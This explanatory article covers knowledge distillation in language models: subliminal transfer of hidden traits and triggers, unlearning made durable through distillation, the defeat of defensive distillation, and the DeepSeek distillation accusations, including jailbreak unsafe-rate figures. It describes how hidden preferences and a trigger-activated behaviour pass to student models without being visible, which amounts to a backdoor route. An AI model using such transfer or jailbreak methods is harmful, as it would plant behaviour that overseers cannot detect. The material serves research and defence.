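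Sampled text was enough to strengthen a skill the model already had. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Sampled text could also pass on a hidden trigger, but less efficiently than matching the teacher's probabilities. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that matched its probabilities on number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French. A student that trained on sampled numbers peaked at 17.0%, with 50 times as much data.

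### How robust is the effect?

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on models that anyone can download. It worked on Qwen and less strongly on Gemma, but Ministral showed almost no effect. Some of the changes were huge. A Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Others went the wrong way, and students of elephant-loving, dog-loving and tiger-loving teachers named those animals less often than the control did.

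Nief, Fu and colleagues are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, whose "rank" limits how many directions the change can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) differed between training and testing.

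The title's claim is probably too strong. When Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, transfer no longer peaked at an intermediate rank. It was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed orders of magnitude more data. A developer who fully fine-tunes on a modest dataset therefore probably faces little risk from this effect. The risk in large distillation runs is less certain, because more data strengthened the transfer.

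*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible account of what the student learns. It argues that the owl prompt acts much like a single fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity. The vector makes the model talk about owls and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the love of owls. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The account would also explain why a prompted teacher behaves as the theorem predicts even though its weights haven't changed, since adding a fixed vector inside a network is much like changing some of its weights.

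The side effects on numbers seem to come from accidental features of one model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer stronger. The student may also pick up something cruder than a preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that training on the numbers shifts a student towards the concept of cats, largely regardless of whether the teacher loves or hates cats.

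A single vector explains skills less well. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the random-network task, and it did as well as the student on ordinary inputs. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, it explained 11% of the variation, compared with 29% for the student.

Several groups, including Feng and colleagues, have also reported transfer between different model families, though it is usually much weaker than transfer between copies of the same model.

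Filtering the data doesn't reliably stop any of this, so some defences change the training itself. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, penalised the student for moving along the direction associated with a trait, which cut malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. But the developer has to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to remove that requirement by training the same base model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher. Each kind of data teaches different skills, while an inherited trait should push the weights the same way every time, so they look for the most consistent direction of change. They can then exaggerate that direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. This worked for animal preferences, but the method always returns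 some direction, even if there is no trait.

### Distillation after unlearning

Developers sometimes want the student to lack a particular ability, such as knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. Training a model to remove such an ability is called "unlearning", but existing methods mostly hide the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation can make the removal last.

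In their clearest experiment, Lee and colleagues used a small language model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. The teacher had the same design but was trained only on English. They trained two students to match the teacher's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, so judging by their outputs, all three models were equally bad at Korean.

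Lee and colleagues then trained all three on Korean text. The student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the others, while the student that started from random weights learned at about the teacher's speed. The same happened in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the abilities to be removed. This is probably because training changes weights only as much as needed to make the outputs match. It can disconnect the parts of the network that handle Korean without erasing them, and further training can quickly reconnect them, whereas the randomly initialised student never had those parts.

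In practice, the teacher has already learned the dangerous material. Developers can apply an ordinary unlearning method to it and then distill it into a randomly initialised network. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it does not pick up an ability that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects those outputs. If the unlearning worked poorly and the outputs still reveal some of the material, the student can learn it.

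Training a network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then uses distillation to repair it, with the undamaged model as teacher. The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is a set of random weights like those of an untrained network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and has 6% of a random weight added to it. With both at 1, none of the old model remains. Greater damage makes the ability harder to relearn but takes longer to repair. The noise matters less than the shrinking.

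At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. This is still far more computation than ordinary unlearning requires, though a developer who was going to distill the model anyway would need little extra.

The results were less impressive in a realistic setting. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but the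 experiment doesn't show how much of the loss more distillation would recover.

### Defensive distillation

An older episode shows how a distilled model can appear to have gained a property it lacks. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make image classifiers err, even if a person can hardly see the changes. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed distillation as a defence. They trained a network at a high temperature and used its soft targets to train a second network of the same design, also at a high temperature. They then ran the second network at temperature 1. On one network, the success rate of the altered pictures fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also held against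 a second standard method of altering pictures.

The protection came from the change in temperature. At temperature 20, a network needs logits of 100, 40 and −20 to give the same probabilities that logits of 5, 2 and −1 give at temperature 1 in the BMW example, so training makes the logits very large. When the temperature is set back to 1, the gap of 60 between the top two logits leaves the runner-up with a probability of about $e^{-60}$, or $10^{-26}$. A small change to the picture then has almost no visible effect on the output. Standard methods for finding harmful alterations follow the gradient, which measures how the output responds to each pixel. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation had reduced these gradients by a factor of $10^{30}$.

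But the harmful alterations still existed. The same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that the large logits only made existing methods of finding these alterations fail. After adjusting for the logits' size, Carlini and Wagner could make a distilled network misclassify 96.4% of images as a class of their choice by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Their longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reported 100% success on both distilled and ordinary networks.

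The distilled network still gave wrong answers to some slightly altered pictures, which a robust classifier would get right. Distillation only made those pictures harder to find by one kind of search, an effect researchers now call gradient masking. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence, and proposed a revised version.

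### What the starting weights decide

In all three cases, the outputs that researchers checked gave an incomplete picture of the model. A student with a preference for owls produced ordinary numbers, a student with a hidden ability in Korean matched the outputs of one that had never learned the language, and a fragile classifier passed the standard tests. In the first two cases, the result depended largely on the student's starting weights.

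In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how sharing a base model with the teacher affects subliminal learning. They used small Pythia models, which exist in several versions with different random initial weights and orders of training data. When students trained on numbers sampled from a teacher with the same base model, 97% ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favorite animal than any control, and the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the base models differed in both initial weights and data order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. But with on-policy distillation, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

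A developer can reduce the risk of a student inheriting its teacher's hidden traits by starting the student from a different base model, at least when training on sampled text. It is less clear that this helps when the student trains on-policy. Behavioural tests alone can't establish whether a student has inherited such traits, and *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* recommends that safety evaluations also examine where a model and its training data came from.

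## The accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

The best-known dispute about distillation began in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained a competing model on the output of OpenAI's models. The main problem has been that DeepSeek keeps its training data private, which makes it difficult to check where the data came from.

### January 2025

That month DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It rivalled the best American models on several tests, and DeepSeek said it had cost far less to build. On 27 January, technology stocks tied to AI lost almost $1 trillion in value. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence.

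Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported the most specific allegation. Its unnamed sources said that in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people who might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets software developers use its models. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, alerted OpenAI, and the two companies began to investigate. Microsoft declined to comment.

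OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, but in Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) it said more cautiously that it was reviewing "indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", and promised to share more as it learned more. In *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI declined to give details but said that it had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts at distillation and had cut off the accounts responsible. That remark was about distillation in general and did not name DeepSeek. Outsiders therefore had statements and anonymous accounts, but no logs, prompts or training data.

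### What the accusation means

DeepSeek, or people working for it, allegedly paid for access to OpenAI's models, collected the text those models wrote, and trained a DeepSeek model on it, breaking OpenAI's terms of service. This method is distillation on sampled text. According to investingLive (2025), the terms forbid customers to use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, so whether a customer breaks this rule depends on what the customer does with the answers. An unnamed person quoted in ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI’s content* described the problem as using distillation "to create your own model for your own purposes".

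Microsoft reportedly observed only the collection of text. Nolan points out that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek did with any text.

People often confuse the alleged act with three others:

| Act | What the copier gets | How it differs from the accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | The teacher itself | The copier has to break into the provider's systems or use an insider, and doesn't need to train anything |
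| Matching soft targets | The teacher's probabilities for each token | The copier needs numbers that many commercial services withhold |
| Training on the open web | Whatever AI-written text people have posted | The copier needs no account with the provider and may not know the text is there |
| Distillation on sampled text from a paid service | The teacher's answers to questions the copier chooses | This is the accusation |

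If a model from another company answers that it is ChatGPT when a user asks what it is, that answer alone doesn't show what the developer did, because at least two of these acts could produce it. The developer might have trained the model on text from OpenAI's API and failed to remove text that identifies the speaker as ChatGPT. Or the developer might have trained it on web pages, many of which contain conversations with ChatGPT, so that "I am ChatGPT" became a likely answer to the question.

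The opposite answer is weak evidence too, because a careful copier would delete every mention of ChatGPT from the data before training. A developer can also teach a model its name with a few examples. DeepSeek's training data for R1 included a category called "self-cognition", which presumably covers such questions. The provider's account records and the developer's training data would be much better evidence than the model's answers about itself.

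### DeepSeek's answer

In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

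In the supplementary material, which also appears in the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that it trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly (the third act in the table), but denies including such text on purpose (the fourth).

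DeepSeek's two statements of denial cover only the base model's training data and R1's reasoning examples. R1 also trained on about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3, an earlier chat model. V3 came out in December 2024, shortly after the activity that Microsoft reportedly saw. The denial could therefore be true even if people linked to DeepSeek collected OpenAI's output in 2024, as long as that output went into V3's fine-tuning or was never used for training.

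There is decent evidence that R1 did not need reasoning from OpenAI's models. To make a precursor, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the base model, rewarding only correct final answers and keeping to a set format. During this training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI also hid the full reasoning of o1, the main reasoning model available at the time, so there was less to copy. Nolan notes, though, that the visible steps in o1's answers might have helped.

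The base model may already have picked up reasoning from AI-written text on the web, with reinforcement learning only bringing it out. DeepSeek itself believes the base model had seen a large amount of worked reasoning. To test this, its researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released any version of o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that the method works without text from o1. It is weaker evidence of how R1 reached 79.8%, since the Qwen model was far smaller and scored far lower.

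Two outside researchers found the denial fairly convincing. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper for *Nature*. He said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. But DeepSeek did not publish its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by a researcher in AI governance, calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits, which would make it possible to check such a denial.

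### The models DeepSeek distilled openly

Some of the confusion arose because DeepSeek also used the word "distilled" for the six small Qwen and Llama models that it trained on about 800,000 samples and released alongside R1. Nobody disputes this distillation, since DeepSeek owned the teacher and anyone could download the student models.

About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning examples. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each question several times, kept only the correct answers, and threw out reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. The rest were the general examples described above. DeepSeek had already trained R1 itself on the full set, almost half of which was mathematics. It did not give the students any reinforcement learning afterwards.

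DeepSeek then compared this with the alternative. It took a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and trained one copy on the samples and another by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps:

| Test | Distilled from R1 | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 72.6% | 47.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.1% | 55.0% |
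| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Both methods have improved since these 2025 results, but the results explain why a company might want to distill a competitor's model. The competitor has already paid for the expensive exploration, and a few hundred thousand good answers transfer much of the benefit. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1, and a company copying a rival's model would not have to pay for the teacher's training. DeepSeek concluded that distillation has limits, and that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

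### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans.

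Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than the 3.4 million it attributed to Moonshot and the 13 million to MiniMax. It said that request metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Any one of the prompts might have come from an ordinary customer, but hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, which revealed the campaigns.

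Some of the requests allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. A plausible reconstruction can serve as training text even when the provider hides the model's real reasoning. Other requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic counts this as distillation, but that is a loose use of the term, because the student model learns to write answers that Claude grades highly and need not imitate anything Claude wrote.

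On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, so that the answers are less useful as training data.

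The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Two of these, OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), were released after that period and cannot have contributed to the R1 of January 2025. The agencies may have had later updates of R1 and V3 in mind. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old enough, but it omits o1, the model that people most suspected DeepSeek of copying in 2025. The advisory therefore supports the general charge against DeepSeek better than it supports the original theory about R1's reasoning.

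The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), who reported this in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run *Global Times*, also wrote that the agencies had provided no evidence. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

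### Terms of service and double standards

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, as Reuters noted in November 2026 in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The American companies rely mainly on their terms of service. A breach of those terms is primarily a dispute between a company and its customer, and the company can close the account or sue. The 2026 allegations are more serious than those of 2025 because they add fake accounts and deliberate evasion of regional restrictions. Sacks went further by referring to possible theft of intellectual property, which implies that OpenAI has ownership rights in the answers beyond its customers' promises.

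Critics accused OpenAI of hypocrisy from the start. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* added in its headline that OpenAI had stolen the data from everyone else, meaning that it had trained on other people's work without permission or payment. OpenAI can answer that its customers accept its terms when they sign up, whereas it had no agreement with most authors on the web. That is a real legal difference, but it won't satisfy writers who never got the chance to set terms. The criticism also doesn't bear on whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleged.

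The Chinese government makes a different charge of double standards. It describes distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Chinese officials reportedly made a similar defence in talks in July 2026. The comparison is only partly fair, because an American company breaks no terms when it distills a Chinese model whose weights were published under a licence that allows distillation. Anthropic, the NSA, CISA and the FBI all accept that the technique is legitimate, but object to how the Chinese companies got access and what they used it for.

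### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The agencies attribute most of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation, and Anthropic says that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it supports export controls on chips, and progress made by copying would not show that the controls have failed. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

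The number of exchanges doesn't settle the matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it used to train its small models. If they averaged about 5,400 tokens each, as those samples did, they would total about 800 million tokens, or 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion used to train V3's base model. But those 800,000 samples were enough to transform a 32-billion-parameter model, so a small amount of text can matter a lot at the end of training.

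For R1, the evidence from R1-Zero suggests that distillation was at most a supplement. The case that distillation mattered is stronger for MiniMax, because Anthropic reported far more traffic and caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that reacts so quickly probably finds the data valuable, though we can't tell from this how good its model would have been without the data.

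### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic also argues that illicit distillation is dangerous because the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic is right about the safeguards. Some, such as the filters that check requests and the staff who investigate suspicious accounts, are outside the model, so training on its text can't transfer them. Others are refusals the model learned in training. A student could learn these too, but only if its training text included refusals, and a company collecting answers about code would have little reason to keep any. Subliminal learning is unlikely to transfer them without such examples, because it works best when teacher and student share a base model.

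However, a company that copies a model can add safeguards of its own. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a reward model for safety, based on 106,000 labelled examples, and it runs a separate "risk control system" around the models it hosts. Its own tests in *DeepSeek-R1* give the share of unsafe answers to 1,120 questions, first asked directly and then inside a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to defeat the model's refusals:

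| Model | Unsafe, asked directly | Unsafe, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

Without its risk control system, R1 was only slightly less safe than GPT-4o when asked directly, but it had almost no resistance to jailbreaks. The system fixed this largely by refusing 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts. People who run R1 themselves don't get that system, and DeepSeek warns that they can also weaken the model's remaining protections with further training.

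These figures don't show that distillation made R1 less safe. V3 has the same base model and resisted jailbreaks much better, so something in R1's later training probably made it easier to jailbreak, and most of that training was DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. A fair test would compare two models from the same lab, one trained with a rival's answers and one without. The more plausible danger is that distillation gives strong abilities sooner to companies that have weaker safeguards or publish weights anyone can alter. Ruberry reports a possible example: Anthropic warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. The US agencies had accused Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, but it is unclear how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from GPT-5.5.
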